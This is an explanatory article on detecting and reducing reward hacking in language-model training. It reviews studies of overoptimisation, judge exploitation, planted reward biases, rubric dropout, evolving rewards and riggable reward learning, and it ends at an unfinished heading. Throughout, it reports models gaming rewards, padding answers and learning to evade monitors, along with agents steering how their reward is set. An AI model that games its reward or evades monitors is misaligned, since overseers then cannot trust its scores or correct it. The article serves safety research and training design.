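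To detect reward hacking, engineers save checkpoints at regular intervals and run each one on the same test tasks. The training judge and a second, reference judge score the same behaviour, and the engineers plot both scores over time. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the reference judge's score falls, the engineers have reason to suspect reward hacking and to go back to the checkpoint where the reference score peaked.

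Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern for reward models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked how the large model scored the language models' answers, which they called the gold score. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so they shifted each model's scores to give the initial policy an average of 0.

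They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two policies give every answer with the same probability and grows as they differ more. With d as its square root, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how much the policy gains from optimisation and β how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1).

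If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2 with a gold score of 1. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2 means choosing the best of about 148 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 would lower the gold score to about 0.66, even though the chosen answer would score higher on the smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

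Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the initial policy had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study did not identify an explicit law for the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the reference and found that the second formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

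A widening gap between the training score and the reference score is weaker evidence of reward hacking than a fall in the reference score. Suppose the training score is true quality plus independent random noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average can then be expected to be only 1 point above average in quality, because the other point is luck. As optimisation continues, the gap widens even though quality keeps rising, at half the rate of the training score. Gao and colleagues proved that such noise cannot make the gold (reference) score fall, so the falls they observed must have another cause.

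### How much of the gain is real?

Mahmoud and colleagues applied the two-judge method to rubrics. They trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions, once in each field with a weak, cheap judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, the training judge and the panel graded the model's answers to 300 test questions using the same rubrics.

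The researchers wanted to know how much of what the model had just learned was real. For each criterion, N is 1 if the training judge credits it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is then

Σ wNJ / Σ wN,

where w is the weight of the criterion and the sums cover all criteria and questions. If the training judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the second, the rate is 3/10 = 30%. If one panel member accepts the second criterion, the rate is zero.

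| Field | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the newly credited weight went to criteria that the panel unanimously rejected. This share also rose in larger models. In medicine with the weak judge, it started near 39% for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions too, and rose by about 25 points.

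The exploitation rate can be high without any reward hacking. Suppose a model has stopped changing, but at each checkpoint its judge wrongly credits a random 15% of the criteria that the answers fail to meet. Some of these will be criteria that the judge rejected at the previous checkpoint. If no other criteria are newly credited, the exploitation rate is 100%. The rate can also rise just because real improvements become rarer.

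The panel's own score doesn't have this problem. In medicine with the weak judge, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 but slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising until at or near the end. The model's score on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, showed a similar decline, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then falling to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but their figures give 19%. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

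They also examined why the training judges had wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. In 36% of these cases the answer met only part of a criterion, in 35% the judge treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as an answer on the right topic without the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge of the same kind may therefore have fewer of the same weaknesses.

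The panel's advantage over the strong training judge is less clear. On a separate set of answers, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' grades with those of medical and scientific experts, using a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to passes and failures. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 and the strong judge about 80, so by this measure the strong judge was as good as the panel. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against either judge, so the test doesn't show how accurate the panel is on answers that exploit a judge.

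### A warning sign without a second judge

Scoring every checkpoint with three large models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a diagnostic that uses only the model's own probabilities, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and sample ten answers to each question. They then calculate how likely the model is to write these same answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The gap is

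Δ = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it),

measured per token (a word or part of a word). If the average log-probability is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.5 without it, the gap is −0.5. As the gap approaches zero, the model becomes more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it writes when it does see it.

These answers made a suitable target because the panel rated them highly throughout training. In medicine with the weak judge, they scored between 0.75 and 0.83, while the model never scored above 0.38 without the rubric in its prompt. Even before training, the model could write answers that met most of the criteria when it was given them.

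In each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was at least 0.91. Two curves that both rise and then level off often correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judges, this happened partway through training, when the training score gave no reason to stop.

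The diagnostic cannot detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, which suggested that the model was still improving. But judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### When the rubric is incomplete

The three panel models judged pairs of answers, one from before training and one from after. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

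| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain and less than 9% on errors or other things it should avoid. Listing the facts a good answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can be misleading or padded. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for what to include but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for what to avoid. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would prevent this.

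The judges without the rubric still had detailed instructions, which listed conciseness and relevance as qualities to rate. The instructions also included guidance that a long answer with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate one, so the judges' preference for the shorter answers is less surprising. Longer answers did contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed as answers to a given question met more of the rubric's content criteria. Whether such an answer is worse depends on whether the reader wants full coverage or few mistakes. The preference for the untrained model was much smaller on HealthBench questions, where 22.5% of the rubrics' weight was on things to avoid, at 57% of the questions with a clear winner under both kinds of judging.

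Using judges that are not given the rubric is still a useful precaution. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tests its gains with two such judges, one from a different model family than the training judge. Each rates answers from 1 to 10, given the question and a reference answer. The paper argues that the score on the training rubric is uninformative because it is bound to rise. However, a score that failed to rise would at least show that training had not worked.

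A simpler check, which doesn't require a second judge, is to plot the scores for groups of criteria separately. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts of a rubric score fall systematically while the total rises. The household would see this if its robot's deliveries became more reliable while its vase score dropped. However, this check can only show losses on criteria already in the rubric.

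### Dropping criteria at random

Engineers can use a second judge's warning to stop training, or they can try to make the reward harder to exploit. Some methods rewrite the rubric during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, instead keep the criteria as written and remove a random selection of them from the reward at each training step. If mₖ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that is left out, the reward is

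R = Σ mₖwₖgₖ / Σ mₖwₖ.

Each selection keeps at least three criteria. Training uses GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All answers in a group are scored on the same selection of criteria so that their scores are comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

Yang and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models with the full rubric and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much per token, scored answers to held-out questions. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

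The next table shows reference scores averaged over steps 400 to 600, by the approximate share of criteria dropped.

| Model size (parameters) | Medicine, none | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, none | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

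The training judge could not have revealed this difference. In the science domain, it credited the largest model with meeting 89.5% of the criteria at step 600 without dropout and 88.3% with either amount of dropout. The reference judge credited the model with meeting 46.0% without dropout, and 51.5% and 53.4% with the two amounts of dropout.

The gains in medicine are less certain. Yang and colleagues trained most versions only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout twice in medicine. The first run scored 26.2, giving the largest medical gain in the table. The second scored 23.1, no better than the model without dropout. The largest model's 7-point gain in science is more convincing, though it comes from a single run.

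Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model still lost 16 to 18 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A team with a reference judge would have done better by stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5% than by continuing with dropout, which averaged 57.4%. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores overstates the peak somewhat, but probably not by 10 points. Dropout therefore looks most useful for teams that lack the resources for a reference judge or have other reasons to keep training.

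Why dropout helps is less clear. On average, it scales every answer's lead over its group by the same factor, so it doesn't penalize tricks more than honest improvements. It also adds noise, and the amount depends on how the lead is spread across criteria. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 6 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of six criteria worth 1 point each. If dropout removes each criterion half the time, both keep an average lead of 3 points. The first answer's lead is always either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 1.2.

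Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, but they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism. The noise wouldn't slow the learning of a template that satisfies many criteria at once, because such a template adds as little noise as a broad improvement does.

Near-duplicate criteria create a similar problem. If three criteria ask for much the same thing and dropout removes each with a 50% chance, it removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so it removes all three 50% of the time. The reported gains over ordinary dropout range from 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the later pair of runs in the repeated medical experiment, and in the earlier pair ordinary dropout did better by 1.1 points.

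### Can a judge's bias bend the curve?

Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the reference judge cannot explain a falling score. If the judge's score is Q + b, where Q is true quality and b is the bias, the change from one checkpoint to the next is

(Q₂ + b) − (Q₁ + b) = Q₂ − Q₁.

A constant bias in the reference judge cancels out when its earlier and later scores are compared, so a drop in the reference score means quality has fallen. The size of the gap between the two judges shouldn't be read as the amount of hacking, because a constant bias in either judge would change it.

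Changes in a reference judge's score match changes in true quality only if the judge's bias is the same amount at every checkpoint. A judge can follow the same faulty rule throughout training and still shift the score by a different amount at each checkpoint, because the answers change. Suppose the judge deducts 1 point for every 100 words, although readers don't mind long answers. During training, true quality rises from 30 to 33 points and average length from 300 to 900 words. The judge's score falls from 27 to 24, so anyone who trusted it would stop training while the system was improving.

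Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot rule out that the reference judge's errors change with the policy, so they looked for other evidence. The ordinary model trailed the dropout models most on demanding criteria, such as comparisons and limitations, and its late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, every late answer ran to the length limit. Anyone can check the repetition and length without a judge, and they make real deterioration the more plausible explanation. They don't show how much of the 21.5-point fall was real, because the same changes in length and style could also have affected the judge's errors.

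If both judges share a bias, their scores can rise together while quality declines. Choosing judges from different model families reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, so people still need to grade some answers, including some from late in training.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting one. Their test environment, CHERRL, trains on

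J_biased = J_unbiased + αb,

where J_unbiased is an ordinary judge's score, b is 1 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so an answer could gain from including the feature even if its ordinary score fell by almost half a point.

The researchers record the two parts separately. The average gap between the biased and unbiased scores is α times the share of answers with the feature, so if α is 0.5, a gap of 0.4 means that 80% of the answers have it. Unlike a gap between two independent judges, this gap shows exactly how common the feature is. Although the rule for the planted bonus is fixed, the average bias grows as more answers earn the bonus.

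Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on two tasks, following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering HealthBench questions. On each task they tried bonuses for certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. They counted reward hacking as starting at the step when both the gap and the frequency of the rewarded feature among high-scoring answers passed set thresholds. Because any choice of thresholds is arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and took the most common result.

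They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

| Task | Feature with a bonus | Early odds ratio | Start of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
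| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |

Within each task, hacking began earlier when the feature had been more common among successful answers, perhaps because training reinforces the feature along with the good work it accompanies. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, and the other two runs showed no hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect that blessing phrases were too rare in VerInstruct, and the required format too rare in HealthBench, for the model to discover the bonus in time. A seriously biased judge can therefore look reliable for hundreds of steps. If the researchers had stopped at step 400, both self-praise runs would have seemed free of hacking.

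In one case from the same experiments, an outside judge did not detect the damage. After training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on a separate test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted bias. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, it scored 10.5 with the bonus and 8.5 without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may also favor self-praise. Their unbiased score could have similar faults, since it also comes from a language model and is unbiased only in that nobody planted a bias in it.

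CHERRL provides a reference step for the start of hacking, so researchers can use it to test detection methods. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs, compares early and late answers and looks for a growing trick, without access to the unbiased score. Its best version missed the reference step by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors that judged steps separately detected no hacking in three of the runs. Since all six runs contained hacking, these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

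### When a monitor's verdict becomes a penalty

A team that can detect reward hacking may want to penalise it during training. As with the penalty for broken vases, this can improve behaviour, but a low count of detected hacks then becomes weaker evidence of improvement, because the policy can increase its reward either by hacking less or by hacking in ways that the monitor misses.

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of hacks and 5% of honest answers. Before training, 20% of the answers are hacks, so the monitor flags 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22% of all answers. After the model is trained with a penalty for each flag, the monitor flags 5%. The hacks may have disappeared, since the monitor would still flag 5% of the honest answers. Or 20% of the answers may still be hacks, with the monitor now catching only 5% of them. The team could have people carefully check 100 unflagged answers. They would find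 no hacks in the first case and about 20 in the second.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that a small language model learned to evade monitors that had been accurate before training. Simulated monitors that made errors at random usually worked as well as real monitors or better, even with the same or lower accuracy, because their errors had no pattern for the model to exploit. Accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor will work during training, as is also true of reward models.

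Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but were more likely to teach the model to evade the monitor. The paper reports some success with changes such as more capable judges, more sensitive thresholds and easier training problems. For one type of monitor, dropping flagged answers from training avoided a form of evasion that penalties had encouraged. In some settings, the improved methods reduced hacking to its level before training. The experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model and loopholes the researchers already knew about, so larger systems with unfamiliar loopholes may behave differently.

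In one paper, when a model learned to evade the monitor it was trained against, three other judges not used in training also became less accurate on its answers. Keeping a judge out of the reward protects it from direct optimisation, but a policy that learns to fool one judge may also fool others with the same weaknesses. The paper notes that stronger judges or better prompts might have stayed more accurate.

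Developers can also keep some evidence out of the reward. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor that reads it may detect a plan to cheat that the final answer doesn't reveal. If a grader whose score affects the reward also reads it, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not its behaviour improves. Hiding the chain of thought from such graders avoids this direct incentive.

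OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders see the chain of thought in some of the training for its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence that this did not damage monitorability, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour, such as deception. Testing this requires some cases where other evidence already shows what the agent did. Without them, when a monitor reports no problems, people can't tell whether the model was honest or its reasoning no longer reveals its misbehaviour.

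## Changing the reward while the policy is training

When a reward starts to fail during training, a team can stop training or correct the reward and continue. The household corrected its delivery rule and continued, and each correction depended on behaviour that the previous version had produced. The household noticed the missing vase penalty because the robot took route A under Version 1, and it heard from the sleeper because the robot then went past the bedroom under Version 2.

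### Why a fixed reward goes stale

Training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, which may be behaviour that the reward's authors never checked.

A reward can also stop distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so it gets no training signal from a group in which every answer gets the same score. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's answers to writing tasks before training and after 120 steps of training on fixed rubrics. The share of groups with identical scores rose from 19% to 53% when the answers were scored with a checklist, but fell from 50% to 34% with continuous scores, so how quickly a reward loses its usefulness depends partly on the scoring method.

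The usual remedy is a loop:

1. Sample the current policy's behaviour.
2. Find where the reward misjudges it or fails to separate better from worse.
3. Revise the reward.
4. Resume training, and repeat.

### New comparisons and a new reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on a reward model learned from people's comparisons of answers. Iterated RLHF repeats the whole process in rounds, each time using answers from the latest policy.

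Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small language models. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answers in place of people. A new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from these choices, and the policy then trained on it for 6,000 steps. The reward model changed on a fixed schedule, and no one had to approve the new one.

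Wolf and colleagues found that training each reward model on all the accumulated comparisons worked far better than using only the newest ones or a sample of constant size. By the fourth round, the full collection was four times as large as the alternatives, so some of its advantage may come from having more data. The delivery robot shows how discarding old evidence can bring back an earlier problem. Suppose the robot has moved to route B, and the household writes its next rule from the latest complaint alone, replacing the vase penalty with the noise penalty. Routes A, B and C now return 6, 1 and 2, so the robot goes back to breaking vases.

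Restarting from the initial policy in every round was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve, while policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. For example, a robot that always takes route A gets no evidence that other routes now score better.

Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every design. The large model that labelled the comparisons also scored the policies, so the final test was not independent. This is reasonable for studying how closely a policy approaches a known standard, but if the large model had scored long answers too highly, each round would have reproduced that bias more accurately and the final score would still have risen.

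### Rubrics that gain criteria

Teams that train on rubrics can add criteria instead of collecting comparisons. Li and colleagues mention two such methods from 2025: online rubric elicitation, which draws new criteria from comparisons between pairs of answers, and the evolving rubrics in DR Tulu, a system for training language models to write research reports. Li and colleagues adapted the evolving rubrics for their own experiments under the name RLER.

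In one version, a language model reads the policy's latest answers after every step and adds criteria to each task's rubric, some for good features and some for bad ones. A filter removes criteria that no longer give the answers different scores, and a cap keeps the list short. The revision is automatic, with no approval beyond the filter. An irrelevant criterion can also produce different scores, so it can pass.

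Rubric Dropout, by contrast, varies which criteria count at each step without adding any, so it cannot supply one that the authors forgot.

### Revising the whole scoring system

EvoRS represents the reward as a graph in which some nodes score an answer and others combine the scores. A revision can change the criteria, how nodes assign points, or how they combine scores. Every five training steps, an agent built on GPT-5.4 checks recent answers and their scores for a fault. If it finds one, it proposes several candidate rewards.

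The system then scores the same recent answers, typically 48 answers to 12 prompts, with the current reward and each candidate. A candidate must run without errors, keep a minimum spread of scores, and not lose more than 0.05 on any of six reliability measures. Among those that pass, the system picks the one that best repairs the fault without disturbing the scores of good answers. If none is better than the current reward, the system keeps the current one. Program rules and language models make all of these decisions without human involvement.

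In one writing run, the agent noticed that answers containing word-count tags and unfilled placeholders still earned high rewards. At step 15 the system added a node that checked for these and multiplied the ordinary score by a number no greater than 1. Because the node multiplied the score instead of adding one more criterion to an average, it could sharply reduce the reward for an otherwise well-written answer.

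Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on writing and roleplay tasks and averaged the scores of three judges.

| Training reward | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric for all prompts | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| RLER, which adds criteria | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| EvoRS, allowed to change only criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
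| EvoRS's final reward, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The roleplay result is much stronger than the writing result. EvoRS beat the fixed per-prompt rubric on 145 of 194 roleplay simulations, but on only 502 of 994 writing prompts, and lost on 463. The writing gain over the starting model was 0.2 points with GPT-5.6-Terra as judge and about 3 points with each of the other two judges. RLER's low scores are weak evidence about DR Tulu itself, because its developers built it for research reports.

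The final EvoRS reward did much worse when the model trained on it from the beginning. This suggests that the order of the revisions matters, since a reward suited to a late policy may be a poor guide for an early one. However, Li and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling the test items, not the training runs, so their estimates do not show how much the scores would change with retraining.

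The final quality test was fairly independent. Its prompts came from different collections than the training prompts, and none of the three judges had supplied rewards or designed revisions. However, one judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, comes from OpenAI, as does GPT-5.4, the model the agent used. All three judges rated EvoRS best on both tasks.

A second test counted reward hacks, but it was not fully independent of the guidance given to the agent. Li and colleagues fixed the hack categories before comparing methods and hid them from the agent. For writing, the categories were fabricated authority, self-certification (stating in an answer that it had met the requirements), and over-optimising one visible quality. But the guidance also told the agent to look for the first two, along with another hack, "dimension coupling". The drop in the writing hack rate, from 7.7% for the starting model to 6.5%,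 therefore partly shows that the agent followed its guidance.

The revisions also slowed training. An average step on the writing task took 802 seconds with EvoRS, compared with 511 seconds with the fixed general rubric.

### Two targets that can conflict

The EvoRS agent diagnoses faults in two properties of the reward. The first is validity on current behaviour, meaning that the reward favours the answers people want among those the policy now gives. To do this, the reward must cover new kinds of answer and resist tricks. The second is usefulness as a learning signal, meaning that answers to the same prompt still get different scores.

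A reward can be accurate without producing different scores within a group of attempts, or the reverse. If all four attempts in a group take route B, adding the noise penalty lowers every score from 4 to 1. The reward is now more accurate, but no attempt scores above the average, so the robot learns nothing from the group. Adding a random number to each score would create differences, but the robot would learn nothing about noise from them.

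The two targets conflict when a correction brings scores closer together. At step 50 of a writing run, the agent proposed a stricter penalty for generic padding. In the comparison, the stricter penalty reduced the spread of scores among answers to the same prompt, and the system rejected the change.

That rule can reject a good correction. Suppose three attempts take route B and one takes route C. Under Version 2 they score 4, 4, 4 and 2, a range of 2 points, and the learner moves towards B. Under Version 3 they score 1, 1, 1 and 2, which halves the range, but the learner now moves towards C, as the household wants. The update is as strong as before because the form of GRPO that Li and colleagues describe divides each score's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Route C's normalised score is −1.73 under Version 2 and +1.73 under Version 3.

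The roleplay results also show that a larger spread of rewards doesn't guarantee a better policy. RLER's reward had more than twice the within-prompt variance of EvoRS's (0.0137 against 0.0063), yet its policy ended up worse than the starting model. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether better answers got higher rewards. Three language models ranked the answers in 480 groups of writing answers without knowing their rewards. EvoRS's rewards matched these rankings better than the other methods' rewards did at most checkpoints. People checked 20 of the groups and agreed with the models on 71% of pairs.

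### Training the reward model on outcomes

*RLAnything* uses the results of tasks to correct a reward model at every training step. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, let a language model judge each step of an attempt three times, as good (+1) or bad (−1). The policy's reward for the step is

R = O + (S₁ + S₂ + S₃)/3,

where O is +1 if the attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the three judgements. Each judgement then earns a reward of its own, R × S. If the attempt succeeds and two of the three judgements are good, R is 4/3. The two favourable judgements earn 4/3 each and the unfavourable one earns −4/3.

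This method needs no new human labels, and nobody has to approve each revision, but the reward model also learns to leave out whatever the outcome test leaves out. If a delivery counts as a success whenever the parcel reaches the study, a judgement that faults the delivery for the broken vase earns −4/3, so training discourages such judgements. Training also compares the three judgements only with each other. When they all agree, the reward model learns nothing from that step, even if they are all wrong.

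The system also makes a task harder when the policy succeeds more than 80% of the time and easier when it succeeds less than 20% of the time. It keeps the new version only if the policy's success rate on it confirms the change in difficulty. Wang and colleagues proved that very easy and very hard tasks give the reward model unbalanced training data, because nearly all attempts at such a task have the same outcome.

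They tested agents that operate a computer and agents that play text games set in a household. The figures are success rates in percent.

| What changes during training | Computer, familiar types of task | Computer, new types of task | Games, familiar rooms | Games, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 40.4 | 16.1 | 39.0 | 44.9 |
| Policy | 48.3 | 19.8 | 51.1 | 59.3 |
| Policy and reward model | 49.6 | 20.0 | 55.6 | 61.8 |
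| Policy, reward model and tasks | 52.1 | 21.3 | 60.2 | 63.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training the policy with a fixed reward model. Updating the reward model added 2.5 to 4.5 points in the games, but only 0.2 points on new types of computer task, which is less than one task out of 139. The final scores depend on whether the agent completed the task, not on the reward model's output, so updating the reward model could not inflate them directly. However, the 230 familiar computer tasks used for testing appear to be the same ones Wang and colleagues used for training, so the new types are the better test.

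### Holding the reward still between revisions

If the reward changes at every step, a rising training score may reflect a change in the reward rather than a better policy (comparing scores across reward versions requires separate methods). *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore freezes the reward within each round and revises it only between rounds. EvoRS does something similar over its five-step intervals.

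Their system tests a draft reward on correct, faulty and borderline examples before using it. It accepts a repair only if the repair fixes at least one error, still judges correctly every earlier example the reward got right, and leaves no example undecided. This would stop the household from replacing the vase penalty with the noise penalty, since the noise penalty would again misjudge route A. But language models supply the reference labels, and if the reward agrees with a wrong label, the system will reject any repair that changes that judgment.

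Feng and colleagues used the frozen reward to help an existing agent revise and select its work, without training a policy. The share of tasks the agent passed in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on one office benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on another. The system had no access to the benchmark scores, so the final test was separate from the revisions.

### When the policy can steer the revision

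In the cases so far, the policy has affected revisions to the reward only by showing its faults. An agent that expects to be scored on the revised reward may also have a reason to steer the revision towards one that is easy to earn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward while trying to maximise it.

They describe a learning process by P(R | h), the probability it assigns to reward function R after the complete history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward depends only on facts about the environment μ, and the agent's actions merely reveal those facts:

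P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

with the sum over all possible environments. A process is riggable if the agent can change the expected reward function, the average over what it might learn, by choosing a different policy.

In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and learns which by asking one parent. The parent's answer becomes the child's reward. The banker reward gives 10 and the doctor reward gives 1. This rule for setting the reward can be good or bad depending on what the parents would say.

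| What the child knows about the answers | Type of learning process |
|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, with banker and doctor equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Influenceable but not riggable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

In the third case, the child chooses the reward by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either reward. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father, even though asking her is worse under both rewards. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an unriggable process never leads to such a sacrifice, and that every riggable process does under some relabelling of its rewards.

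The process that sets an agent's reward can go wrong even if the agent cannot rig it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent is rewarded for white or for black winning a game of chess, and the agent can swap the two rewards before the toss. Swapping them leaves the chance of each at 50%. But if the toss also decides which side the agent plays, so that it would normally be rewarded for its own side winning, swapping the rewards means it is always rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

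In another experiment, agents trained by Q-learning in a small grid, where each step cost 0.1 points and the mother's answer counted as correct. When both parents would say doctor, one agent avoided asking, so it stayed undecided between the two rewards. It took the banker's money, which was worth 4.9 points by its own estimate but −0.1 by the correct reward. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father, who was closer. It expected 5.2 points but earned 2.45 on average. An agent that learned only from the mother expected and earned 5.0. In both cases, the agent that performed worse expected the higher score.

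The proposed remedy is to define the correct reward by what would have happened under some fixed default behaviour. For example, an agent told to follow whatever rule somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now could write the rule itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were told instead to follow the rule that somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on. But designers would have to define that default precisely in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

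The training loops described earlier have less of this problem than an agent that plans across reward revisions. In iterated RLHF, each round reinforces answers for their score on the current reward model, so the policy isn't rewarded for making the next reward model more lenient. A policy has that incentive when a single return includes rewards from before and after the change, as it might for an assistant trained on a user's satisfaction over months.

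### Whose preferences count

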